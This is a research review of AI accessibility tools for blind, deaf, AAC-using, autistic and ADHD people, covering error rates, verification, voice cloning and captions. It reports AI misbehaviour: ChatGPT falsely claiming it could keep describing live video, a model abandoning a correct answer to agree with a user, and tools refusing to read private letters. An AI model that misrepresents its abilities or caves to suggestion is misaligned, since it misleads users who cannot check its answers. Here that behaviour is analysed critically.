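*VIABench* (2026) is closer to everyday use because it uses videos collected from blind people. Because they can't see the scene, their questions often contain mistaken assumptions about it, which a good tool has to correct. Closed models, which are available only through their developer's service, generally did this much better than models anyone can download. In one example, the user was on an ordinary staircase, and the downloadable models described a nonexistent escalator malfunction. Error rates therefore probably also depend substantially on which model an app's developer chooses.

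### Harmful mistakes and privacy

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed a much larger group of 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025 (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, and 368 were blind or had low vision. Every respondent used AI at least occasionally, and 72% had a bachelor's degree or more, so the results don't represent disabled Americans in general.

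Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers about visual description in more detail. They left out 73 people whose later answers showed that they hadn't really used such tools, so their figures differ from those in the earlier report. Of the blind and low-vision respondents, 79% used AI visual description, about half of them daily. Reading text was the most common purpose, at 93%. If the diary study is a guide, reading text is also where the tools make the most mistakes.

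Among blind and low-vision users, 21% reported a mistake that had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind users can't check a description by eye and use the tools for more serious things, such as financial and medical papers. Both reasons seem plausible, but a simpler explanation is that blind users use the tools more often, so they have had many more chances to run into a harmful mistake. Only 9% of sighted users use them daily. The survey doesn't show that any single description is more dangerous for a blind person.

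However, people could report only the mistakes they had noticed. One respondent used AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medication and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. They caught the error because a tube of cream doesn't contain tablets. If the instructions had been to apply the cream four times a day instead of two, they might have followed them and never reported the error. Another respondent avoided serious errors on a tax form only by checking with a person.

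Disabled users were also somewhat more likely than other users to call the descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%). The pattern was reversed for captions, and Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people can detect caption errors more easily than description errors. That fits the idea that blind users miss some mistakes, but the gap is small, the disabled group included many sighted people, and more practised users may get better results.

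The survey also asked whether people would rather have an AI or a human read them something sensitive. If the AI neither saved nor shared the images, 60% of both disabled and non-disabled users preferred the AI. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of non-disabled users did. Many blind people may therefore see AI as a way to keep their affairs private, but mainly if it doesn't save or share the images.

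People may not do what they say they would prefer. One of Dey and colleagues' interviewees had been wary of photographing things like cards but now did it more, because "convenience kind of wins". Refusals can reduce people's privacy, because someone whose app won't read a private letter may have to show it to a neighbour instead. VisionPal read out a whole letter about one man's salary but refused to read similar details from another man's post.

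### Checking an answer without sight

A blind person who is told that a shirt is red can't check by glancing at it. They need other evidence, and what is available depends on the task. Researchers call this the verification problem. It is worst when the answer exists only in print or colour, which touch and hearing can't reveal.

Even when people know that something has gone wrong, they may not know why. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* and found that they often blamed themselves for mistakes. One said "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the tool couldn't be expected to identify what was in the photo if the lighting or distance was wrong. Blurred and dark photos do cause errors, but a user who can't see the photo can blame it for almost any failure, even when the photo is good. They may then keep trusting the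 model and try to take better photos.

People have nevertheless worked out a number of checks:

- Touch and movement. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) reached for an object or used a cane to test where the tool had placed it. They generally trusted answers about location less than answers on other tasks.
- Barcodes. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees scanned the barcode on a tin before asking for a description. If the scan gave "beans", the description should mention beans too.
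- Repetition. Another took three or four photos from different angles and believed the answer if it kept coming back the same. Some people also compare different AI tools.
- A sighted person. Several people did this for medication, documents or money, where they didn't want to risk an error.

Repeated readings of a label are probably a weaker check than they seem. If a tool misread one label in five and its errors were independent, the chance of three wrong readings in a row would be under 1%. But if an unusual typeface causes the error, the tool may well make the same mistake from every angle, and then three matching answers are hardly better than one. Disagreement is more useful because at least one of the answers must be wrong, and *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) explores showing users such variations directly. A barcode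 is a better check than another photo because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the picture, but it identifies the product without giving the expiry date.

Asking a human the important questions is a good policy, and most of the people in these studies seem to follow some version of it. Dey and colleagues point out that the policy depends on users recognising in advance which questions are important. Asking an app which of two jars is the peanut butter may seem trivial, but the answer matters if a guest has an allergy. Dey and colleagues also worry that trust earned on trivial questions will carry over to serious ones.

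An answer can also be accurate and still leave out what the user needed. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people listened to descriptions of 3D computer models, asked questions and then rebuilt the shapes in clay. Sighted researchers played the AI, reading from prepared scripts, so hallucination wasn't the problem. Participants could form a general impression of an object but consistently struggled to specify a change to it, because this depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. Designing objects is unusually demanding, but a user could similarly miss a deadline on the back of a letter because they didn't know to ask about it.

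### Talking to a live camera

Live video might solve some of these problems, since the user can turn an object round and keep asking questions. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested live video with six blind people and two with low vision. The participants used ChatGPT's voice mode with the phone camera on, a feature released in December 2024, to identify products, find an umbrella and make their way around unfamiliar places.

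ChatGPT worked best when the object was still and clearly in view. One participant held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, and it correctly picked the 70% bar. Unlike a fixed caption, it could also help someone take a better picture. When glare hid a label, it suggested tilting the bar away from the light, and could then read the label.

When the answer wasn't visible to the camera, ChatGPT often gave a plausible guess. One participant asked about the calories in some juice cartons and got a typical figure of 150 to 170 per serving, but none of the cartons in the test had more than 100. ChatGPT told another participant, who was facing a wooden door, that the lift should be behind it. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had assumed this from the usual layout of buildings. Such guesses are hard to catch because they're reasonable, and a listener can't tell them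 from a reading of the label unless the tool makes the difference clear.

ChatGPT also misdescribed its own abilities. Most participants asked whether it could keep describing things as the camera moved, and it said it could. One man doubted this and tested it by panning the camera around the room. He got no further description and concluded that ChatGPT was lying to him. Another participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

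The most worrying result about checking answers came from a woman holding two bottles of spray, both scented with ruby grapefruit. ChatGPT identified the scent correctly, but changed its answer when she asked whether it was sure that it wasn't peppermint citrus. When she then asked what the label said, it answered "peppermint citrus", and it later apologised for its original, correct answer. Sakib and colleagues' interviewees liked conversational tools partly because they could challenge an answer, and one described a tool correcting "red" to "maroon" when asked if it was sure. But if a model tends to agree with whatever the user suggests, a changed answer isn't good evidence that the first one was wrong. An open question, such as "What is the scent?", is probably safer than one that suggests an answer.

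Several participants compared the experience to talking to a person. One man said the cheerful, realistic voice gave "that false sense of security", although he had found the tool "dead wrong on certain things". A woman worried that constant encouragement such as "you're almost there" could send someone over a step. Others were more cautious, and one said she would put her safety above convenience every time. ChatGPT showed a written warning against using live video for navigation or safety decisions, but it disappeared quickly and screen reader users couldn't access it.

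This was a two-hour study in which two researchers walked beside each participant. Many of the errors also became obvious quickly, because someone who follows bad directions soon fails to find the door. A person using such a tool to read a medicine bottle at home would get much less feedback.

### Declining to answer

A tool that declined to answer whenever the picture was inadequate would remove much of the need to check its answers. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, along with tasks such as reading Braille from photos, recognising assistive devices and answering questions in several languages. The tests were based on a survey of 106 users. All the models were freely available, and there were 13 of them according to Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain,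 blind users have to trust it*.

The researchers included some images and videos that didn't contain enough information for a reliable answer, to see whether the models would decline. The models often answered without any sign of uncertainty. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions got the most confident answers, even when the material was insufficient. The models tested are all from before 2026 and don't include the leading commercial ones, so the results may not hold for current tools. But the results fit with the diary study, where all 59 refusals in the table above were on questions that the photo could have answered, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a tool declines the right questions.

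It's also easy to overestimate how well newer models recognise when they can't answer a question. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), many abstention tests offer "unanswerable" as one of the choices. They measure whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question when prompted, but a blind user asking for a dose doesn't offer that choice. Some tests also contain giveaways. One made its questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in a table, and a simple classifier could identify over 99% of them from the image alone.

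### Is the problem human-like style or the inability to check?

None of these studies varies a tool's style while holding constant the user's ability to check its output. Chang and colleagues' participants all heard the same kind of cheerful voice, with no plain version for comparison. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found more trust in VisionPal than in their earlier captioning app, but VisionPal was also more accurate, not just more conversational, so some of the extra trust was deserved.

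Some indirect evidence suggests that checking matters. Disabled people in the AFB survey thought the descriptions were more accurate than non-disabled people did, though both groups presumably used similar tools with a similar style. Participants in *Say It My Way* were most sceptical about locations, which they could test with a hand or a cane. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people could tell good AI advisers from bad ones only with feedback, which a blind person reading labels alone often doesn't get.

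Many of the errors would be just as misleading without any human-like features. VisionPal was a text chat, and the researchers gave the model no personality instructions. If it misreads a dose of 100 mg as 200 mg, a flat synthetic voice will mislead the listener as much as a warm one. Several participants in the diary study preferred neutral language, and one called the app's use of emotional phrases such as "warm setting" "manipulative".

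Style could still make things worse. Yazan and colleagues thought that warmth led uncertain people to accept wrong answers. If that's right, warmth might have a larger effect on blind users, who are more often uncertain about what is in front of them, but nobody has tested this. Asking again is one of the few checks that are always available, and the spray bottle example suggests that an agreeable model can make it unreliable.

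A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of a human-sounding style from the effect of being unable to check. Researchers could give blind participants a mixture of right and wrong descriptions of real objects, in either a plain or a warm, human-sounding style. They could let half of each group check with a barcode scanner or a sighted helper, then count how many wrong descriptions people acted on. Being unable to check would probably matter more for labels and doses, because a short, plain, wrong answer gives a blind reader little reason to suspect it. Style may matter much more in live conversation, where encouragement and agreement can affect what someone does next.

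## What do captions, synthetic voices and signing avatars do for people who hear, speak or sign differently?

Captions, synthetic voices and signing avatars can help people take part in conversations that they would otherwise miss or join too late. But some of the words they convey may be the machine's. A speech-generating device may say a sentence that its user only partly wrote, and a caption may show a colleague using a word she never said. People therefore have to ask whose words they are getting and whether the words are right. The danger depends a lot on who can spot a mistake. Someone using a speech device knows what they meant to say and can usually read the sentence before the device speaks it, but a deaf person reading captions often has nothing to compare them with.

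### Why speaking through a device is slow

With a speech-generating device, the user selects letters, words, symbols or stored phrases, and text-to-speech software reads them aloud. Some people type or touch a screen. Others look at one key after another while a camera tracks their eyes, or operate a single switch, which may take several presses for each letter.

*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute and some text-based augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) at as little as 2. Typing by eye gaze is usually slower than 10 words a minute. At 8 words a minute, a 12-word reply takes a minute and a half, during which a friend who is speaking could say more than 200 words. Frisch and colleagues note that the delay can lead listeners to think badly of the person typing.

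Storing phrases in advance helps in predictable situations. *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jamie Preece, who has cerebral palsy, keeps 21 ways of asking for a cup of tea on his device. But people can't prepare replies to remarks they don't expect. Gavin Clifton, an author and AAC user, writes in *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, published by the British AAC organisation Communication Matters, that by the time he has built a sentence, the conversation has moved on several topics. He often deletes the sentence or uses a short, stored version instead.

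### Turning a few letters into a sentence

Language models can reduce the number of letters a person has to select. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes SpeakFaster, a system that accepts only the first letter of each word. To say "I saw him play in the bedroom", the user types "ishpitb". The model then offers five sentences that fit those letters and the conversation so far, and the user picks one for the device to speak.

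Many sentences share the same initials, so the earlier turns of a conversation help the model work out which one is meant. In simulations on short written dialogues, a model given only the initials and the earlier turns found about two-thirds of the phrases. Without those turns, it found roughly half as many.

If the right sentence isn't among the five, the user can type part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model suggests new sentences. If a suggestion is wrong by only one word, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can select that word and choose another that starts with the same letter. As a last resort, they can spell out everything. Users can therefore still say anything, but predictable sentences take much less effort than unusual ones.

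Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, typed with their eyes 29% to 60% faster using SpeakFaster than using conventional prediction. In a separate test, 19 people who didn't use communication aids typed by hand, and their overall speed hardly changed. This is probably because a quick typist loses time reading the five suggestions, while someone typing by eye saves more time with each letter they can skip. Two people are too few to show what a typical user would gain. Even a 60% gain would only take someone from 8 words a minute to about 13, which is less than a tenth of the speed of ordinary speech.

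Newer models are better at guessing what an abbreviation stands for. Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro abbreviations made mostly of initials and asked for five expansions of each, in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*. When the model was also given details of the speaker's surroundings, mood and purpose, one of the five had the intended meaning up to 88% of the time, about twice the rate without those details. A second language model judged whether the meanings matched.

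That figure probably overstates how well the technology works. The researchers had used the same moods and purposes to generate the test sentences, so the model was given some of the information that went into them. A real device would have to infer the moods and purposes, perhaps from a camera and microphone, and Frisch and colleagues think it is unclear whether AAC users or the people around them would want that. The model's best score was 73% on opening remarks that people had written about photographs.

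A wrong expansion can also be a plausible sentence. The letters "hwtgoap" could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or, as Lacosse and colleagues point out, "how we think governs our actual perception". A user who meant the first would reject the second at once. A sentence on the right topic but with a slightly different meaning is more tempting to accept, because correcting it takes effort. Unlike a blind person using a description tool, an AAC user can easily tell that a sentence is wrong, but may not have the time or energy to fix it.

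### Speed against control over the wording

*Why So Serious?* (2024) tested this trade-off with jokes, which depend on both timing and exact words. Five AAC users tried up to four interfaces, all of which transcribed the conversation and proposed humorous comments. One interface let users choose which remark to joke about, and participants rated it best at matching what they wanted to say. A fully automatic interface proposed a single joke, and users could do little more than accept it, make minor edits or ask for another.

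Three of the four people who tried the automatic version rated it as effective, and some participants liked it more than the researchers expected. One man called it the best so far because it was simple, but he also found it difficult to wait for suggestions that didn't match what he was thinking.

Two participants, one using a joystick and the other eye gaze, had trouble scrolling through the transcript and never used the feature that gave other people the most control. This seems to me the most important result in the study, although it comes from only two people. More control usually requires extra selections, so people who find each selection hardest may have the least control over their own words.

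*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial with one person, its lead author Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full time for over a decade. He saved his side of face-to-face conversations for seven months, and the team trained a language model on those messages. He then used the model for three months. As he typed, it suggested how the sentence might continue, and he could accept all, part or none of the suggestion.

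He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but speeds varied widely between messages. He also chose when to accept suggestions, so the gap may partly reflect what he was saying. Suggestions worked well when he was explaining his research but were nearly useless when he was helping a friend debug code, and he rejected all 130 suggestions he received at an airport.

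Even good suggestions could change what he said. Once, the model added that a researcher had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but it was accurate and he accepted it. He still felt that such messages were his own, and he rated his control over his voice at 3.94 out of 5 on average. But over time, he noticed that the model's suggestions were leading him towards familiar phrases and topics.

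The recording changed his behaviour before the model existed. He swore less and held back dark jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team removed some of the remaining rude messages before training, so the model learned from messages that were politer than he normally was.

### Whose words?

People often read Weinberg's screen while he typed, so they could see suggestions that he hadn't accepted. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The friend's suspicion was nearly always wrong, since almost 98% of Weinberg's messages contained no accepted suggestion. Besides the risk of trusting the machine too much, listeners may trust the person less and credit the software with things he wrote himself.

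Some AAC users object to prediction for related reasons. Moulam (2026), in *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC*, worries that predicted replies could lead users who are more vulnerable to give answers they wouldn't have chosen. This is especially serious when someone else acts on the answer. If a doctor asks about pain and the device offers "I'm fine", a tired patient may select it because it is there. Moulam also worries that people could switch AI features on or off by accident, and that a general-purpose model might predict disabled people's own vocabulary poorly, leaving them with more to spell out.

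Clifton thinks the usual worry about authenticity overlooks how slow communication affects a person. He writes that the version of himself who spelled out every sentence while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me". He now uses an AI tool that turns keywords into natural-sounding remarks. But he also writes songs slowly, without generative AI, and wants to decide for himself which pace a moment needs.

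Human helpers can change people's words too. For 36 years Preece relied on others to interpret his speech and gestures, and when he swore about someone, a helper might report only that "Jamie doesn't like him". His device now has several pages of swear words, and it says exactly what he selects, which gives him more control than a tactful helper does. He could lose some of that control if a predictive model favours polite wording.

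Clifton and Moulam both want the user to decide, and differ mainly over how likely the user is to do so in practice. That probably depends on the person. Weinberg can read, type on a full keyboard and reject a suggestion by continuing to type. Someone who finds it hard to read five options, or to reject them, has much less protection against unwanted suggestions.

### Banking and cloning a voice

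A device's voice can also misrepresent its user, even when every word is right. Preece chose a stock British voice called "Graham" because it was clear and the least unsuitable one available. Many of his friends use it too, so in a meeting one person can get the credit for another's idea. Preece is a proud Yorkshireman, but he rejected a newer Yorkshire voice because it came from a different part of the county from his. After 12 years with Graham, he considers the voice his own and wouldn't change it.

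*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users about their voices. Average satisfaction was 3.42 out of 5, but 57% gave a low rating to how easily they could personalise the voice. The eight non-binary respondents were less satisfied, averaging 2.62, and some said they had to choose between a very masculine voice, a very feminine one and a child's. One respondent said that sounding human wasn't a priority and that they would quite like their voice to confuse people about their gender.

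In voice banking, people who expect to lose their speech record themselves while they can still speak clearly, and a company builds a synthetic voice from the recordings. This used to take a lot of work. Neva, in *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS*, recalls that quality checks kept rejecting her husband's recordings until he gave up. According to the Les Turner ALS Foundation, Monica O'Callaghan, who has ALS, finished banking her voice but never thought the result sounded like her. Years later she gave a speech at her daughter's wedding in an AI voice that did sound like her.

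Newer voice cloning needs much less material. The model takes a short recording, its transcript and some new text, and turns the new text into speech in a similar voice. It can often work from old recordings, which helps people who have already lost their speech. *How AI gave me my voice back*, in Maclean's, describes a voice made from a work presentation, film festival interviews and clips from friends and family. People who have never spoken have no such recordings, although some services can blend the sounds they do make with a donor's voice.

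In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested voice cloning on people about to have major surgery for tongue cancer. They recorded each patient on a phone for roughly 30 to 60 seconds and gave the model a 10- to 12-second clip. Eight of the 34 recordings weren't good enough to use. For the other 26 patients, speaker-identification software generally rated the clone about as similar to the patient's voice as parts of the patient's own recording were to each other.

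After the operation, patients and relatives listened to the clones and filled in a questionnaire. They gave their highest ratings to whether the voice belonged to the patient and whether they would trust it to speak for them, and lower ratings to naturalness and emotional comfort. This suggests that a voice can seem like someone's own without seeming entirely natural. But the questionnaire hadn't been validated, and nobody in the study used the voice in conversation, so the study can't show whether cloning improves daily life.

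Strangers may care more about whether they can follow the voice. A study reported in the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) found that cloned voices were easier to understand in background noise than the people they copied. That would be useful in a café, but it doesn't show whether listeners feel they are hearing the person. One deaf participant in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), which explored text-to-speech for deaf people, said colleagues disliked the text-to-speech voice because it sounded like a robot.

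A personal voice may not be the right goal for everyone. Several participants in that study didn't want a copy of their own voice, for privacy reasons. Preece and colleagues question whether a synthetic voice should be an exact replica, especially for someone who has never spoken that way. A voice that runs on a company's servers can also change without its owner's consent. When the voice company ElevenLabs updated its model, the Argentine voice that Weinberg had carefully refined began shifting accent mid-sentence. Moulam raises the possibility that a voice might work only online or only while someone pays a subscription.

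A realistic voice clone makes impersonation easier, and whether the law requires a label on one is a separate question. But when a patient uses a clone to speak words they chose, the human-like voice gives listeners a true impression of who is speaking, unlike a human-like voice given to a chatbot.

### When a machine has to understand unusual speech

Many people with ALS would rather use their own speech than a device in most situations, even if others find it hard to follow, according to *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*. Speech recognition could help them if it recognised their words, but developers have trained most recognisers mainly on typical speech.

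Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "Call my brother Dan at noon" and the software transcribes "Call my mother at noon", it has got one word wrong and missed another, so the error rate is two in six, or 33%.

In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (2021), Jordan Green and colleagues tested speech recognisers on short phrases from 432 people with a range of speech impairments. Recognisers trained on typical speech had a median error rate of 31%. Adapting them to each speaker cut that to 4.6% and made them more accurate than expert human transcribers. Today's general recognisers are probably better than those of 2021, but the gap shows how much a system can gain from learning one person's speech. Each participant had to record at least 300 phrases,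 though, which is a lot to ask of someone who finds speaking tiring.

Voice assistants also have a problem with pauses. They commonly use a short silence to decide that the user has finished. People in conversation usually leave only a fraction of a second between turns, so a designer who wants the assistant to feel natural will keep the wait short. Suppose the wait is 0.8 seconds, and someone who stutters says "Set a timer for", gets stuck for two seconds, and then says "fifteen minutes". The assistant has already replied to half a sentence, whereas a human listener could see that the person was still trying to speak.

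Here, making a machine more human-like in one respect makes it less accessible. Waiting longer only partly solves the problem, because a three-second wait would delay every reply by three seconds. CANAXESS's *Accessible voice UX*, a design guide, recommends that the system adapt its waiting time to the speaker and situation, and let the user override it. It also recommends letting people correct one word without repeating the whole request and choose their own wake word, since a person may get stuck on a fixed one.

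Colin Lea and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter. They adjusted a consumer speech recogniser so that it cut people off 79.1% less often and its word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%.

Software that removes repeated words also raises a question of authorship, because it edits what someone said. A repetition may be a stutter, or it may be deliberate, as in "very, very sorry". CANAXESS suggests letting people choose between an exact transcript and a tidied one, and making every change visible and reversible.

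### Captions

AI captions use the same technology, but the person reading them often isn't the person speaking. The AFB survey described earlier included 842 people who used AI captions. Hanuschock and Silverman asked whether a caption mistake had ever harmed them:

| Caption users | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf and hard of hearing | 13 of 54 | 24% |
| Hearing, with another disability | 57 of 473 | 12% |
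| Not disabled | 14 of 315 | 4% |

(The published report gives 15% for the middle group, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Higher stakes, difficulty checking the output and more frequent use may all contribute to the gap, as with blind users of description tools. About 54% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users read AI captions daily, compared with 20% of hearing users. The group had only 54 people, so the true share harmed could easily be 15% or 35%.

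Caption mistakes could be serious. Captions gave one person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another saw a caption that attributed a racist slur to a colleague who hadn't said it. That mistake could have harmed the colleague as well as the reader, and the colleague might never have known why people were upset with her. Respondents also complained that captions handled accents, technical terms and background noise poorly. One said they were "horrible" at transcribing some AAC devices, which means an AAC user may spend a minute composing a sentence that the captions then garble.

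Overall, 64% of caption users thought human captions were better than AI captions, 22% thought they were equally good and 14% preferred AI. Disabled users were less likely than non-disabled users to call AI captions "mostly accurate" (50% compared with 59%). This is the reverse of the pattern for visual descriptions.

Silverman and colleagues' explanation that caption errors are easier to detect is partly convincing. About 63% of the disabled people who used visual descriptions were blind or had low vision, but only about 10% of the disabled people who used captions were deaf or hard of hearing. Most of these caption users could compare the words with the sound. But non-disabled users could do the same and gave captions higher ratings, so the ability to check can't be the whole explanation. Disabled users may also depend on captions more, and so be less forgiving of mistakes that others barely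 notice.

### Signing avatars

Many deaf people have a sign language as their first language and the written language as their second, so captions don't meet every deaf person's needs. A signing avatar could in principle give them public information in their own language when no interpreter is available. The system has to translate the text into a sign language, which has its own grammar and word order, and then animate the result.

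Signers convey meaning with their faces and heads as well as their hands. In American Sign Language, for example, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a headshake can make a sentence negative. An avatar with a still face might sign "You are taking the tablets" when it should ask "Are you taking the tablets?" Signers also use the space in front of them to keep track of people and things. A signer might place a doctor on the left and a patient on the right, then move the sign for "give" from left to right to show that the doctor gives something to the patient, or from right to left to show the reverse.

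Some realism that would be decoration in a chatbot is necessary in a signing avatar. People need to see expressive eyebrows, a mobile mouth, clear eye direction and accurate movement to understand the signing. Realistic skin and a fashionable haircut aren't necessary for understanding, although they may affect whether people want to watch the avatar.

In a joint 2018 statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters accepted that signing avatars could be useful for fixed information prepared in advance, such as customer information in hotels and railway stations. They warned against using avatars to replace human interpreters, particularly for live information. This distinction still makes sense even though the animation has improved. Deaf reviewers can check a fixed announcement before anyone relies on it, but they can't check a live conversation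 in advance. A human interpreter can also notice a puzzled look and ask what the speaker meant.

Better animation could make translation errors harder to notice. Deaf viewers have good reason to be wary of an avatar that moves stiffly and leaves out facial grammar, but a fluent avatar can make a wrong instruction look clear and natural, even when the translation has dropped the word "not". In a hospital, the hearing staff usually can't read the signing and the deaf patient may not have access to the original text, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

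For the same reason, a test of whether people understand an avatar can miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose the original text reads "Do not eat before the operation" and the avatar signs "Eat before the operation". If every viewer correctly reports what the avatar signed, it will get a perfect score for comprehension. The test has to compare viewers' answers with the original text.

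## Do autistic people and people with ADHD benefit from a patient conversation partner?

Many autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) say they do. They use chatbots to work out what a message means, rehearse difficult conversations, break work into steps and ask the same question again without annoying anyone. But most of the evidence comes from people who chose to post about their experiences online, so it can't show how common the benefits are. The most relevant controlled trial had only 30 participants and tested a purpose-built practice program rather than ChatGPT. Most of the practical benefits seem to need only plain dialogue, though rehearsal and emotional support may depend more on a human-like manner.

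### What people say they use chatbots for

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, searched 61 Reddit communities that serve neurodivergent people. "Neurodivergent" describes people whose minds work differently from most people's, including autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia. The researchers found enough material on autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, and identified 20 uses of AI in 1,653 posts, comments and replies from November 2022 to January 2024. In the autism communities, 35% of the entries concerned communication with other people and 28% emotional well-being. In the ADHD communities, the largest category was work and productivity, at 26%.

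Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, looked only at autistic users, over a longer period that ended in September 2025. They started with 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. A language model filtered out the irrelevant ones, and two researchers checked a sample of 162 posts. One researcher then went through the remaining 3,984, labelled passages that described a benefit or a risk, and grouped them into themes:

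| | Theme | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Translating between autistic and neurotypical communication | 86 |
| Benefit | Starting and organising tasks | 58 |
| Benefit | Understanding one's autistic identity | 50 |
| Benefit | Coping with strong emotions | 45 |
| Risk | Reinforcing delusional thinking | 18 |
| Risk | Losing one's own voice | 16 |
| Risk | Conflict with one's ethical principles | 16 |

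In a typical case of translation, a user wanted to tell a colleague that they had asked for help three times in a week and got only vague replies. ChatGPT turned this into a neutral message asking the colleague to take the lead on the problem. Another user wrote that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and said the reply helped.

The table lists nearly five times as many benefits as risks, but this doesn't mean benefits are five times as common. People who gave up on ChatGPT may have little reason to post about it. Ma and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the posters were autistic or that they wrote their posts without AI. The posters were probably more fluent and more comfortable with technology than autistic people in general, and the study tells us little about people who don't speak.

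For people with ADHD, the hard part of a task can be starting it. One participant in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) said AI could replace one big, vague task with "here are the little things, and this is the next one". Others worried that another app would distract or overload them.

The AFB survey found something similar among students. About half of the 279 respondents who had recently taken a course used AI to help them learn, and 61% said it made learning easier. One disabled student who had trouble focusing valued a tutor "who never tires of helping explain something to me" and never thought the student was stupid. The survey included 228 people with ADHD and 128 autistic people, but Silverman and colleagues don't give separate learning results for either group.

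### How much of this needs a human-like manner?

No study seems to have given these users a warm and a plain version of the same tool. But we can make a reasonable guess from what each task requires:

- Breaking work into steps. This needs a model that can divide up a task, and may not need conversation at all. Goblin Tools, which Carik and colleagues mention, does it with a set of simple, single-purpose tools.
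- Asking again. This needs turn-taking. A chatbot doesn't get tired of a question, whether its tone is warm or flat.
- Reading and adjusting tone. The model has to know how people use language, but it can explain this in a neutral way.
- Rehearsing a conversation. The model has to play a person fairly convincingly during the exercise, though it can give feedback plainly.
- Calming down or feeling listened to. Warmth probably matters most here.

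Even when people use a chatbot for emotional support, part of the appeal is that it isn't a person. One autistic user in Ma and colleagues' study liked that it "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Others used it to avoid overburdening people they loved. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which autistic workers preferred AI to colleagues for advice on communication because it was more available, neutral and private.

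### Answers that are hard to check

An autistic person who asks a chatbot whether an email is sarcastic can read the email, unlike a blind person asking about a label. But neither the user nor the model has access to what the sender meant. The user could ask the sender, but may be using the chatbot to avoid an awkward conversation.

Some of the people whose posts Ma and colleagues studied had pasted arguments into a model to find out whether the other person was manipulating them. A model that tends to agree with users is unreliable for this, especially if the user has already said they suspect the other person. A wrong answer could damage a friendship, and the user might never learn that it was wrong.

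Self-diagnosis has the same problem. One user asked ChatGPT for a questionnaire based on the official diagnostic criteria and concluded "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Another first learned that they were autistic through ChatGPT, and a professional confirmed it a year later. Ma and colleagues count such uses as a benefit, but also quote a user who warned others against self-diagnosis because ChatGPT is "coded to agree with you". They list this warning under the risk of delusional thinking. The warning is sensible, but it is weak evidence for that risk because it doesn't describe anyone's delusions.

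People with ADHD may be able to check an answer but find it hard to keep doing so. *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026) examined how people with ADHD learn from videos. Five participants used AI to turn content into summaries, highlights or notes. Nine were hesitant to use AI for learning, partly because checking its output takes sustained effort. Summaries are most useful to people who can't get through a whole video, but the surest way to find a summary's errors is to watch the video.

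### A controlled trial of conversation practice

The clearest controlled evidence concerns Noora, a Stanford University chatbot that helps autistic people practise empathetic replies. *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies of it. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 either to use Noora for about four weeks or to join a waiting list.

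The Noora group aimed to do ten exercises a day, five days a week. In each one, Noora presented a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user judged whether it was positive, negative or neutral, and then replied. Noora assessed the reply and suggested a better one if it was off-topic or unsupportive.

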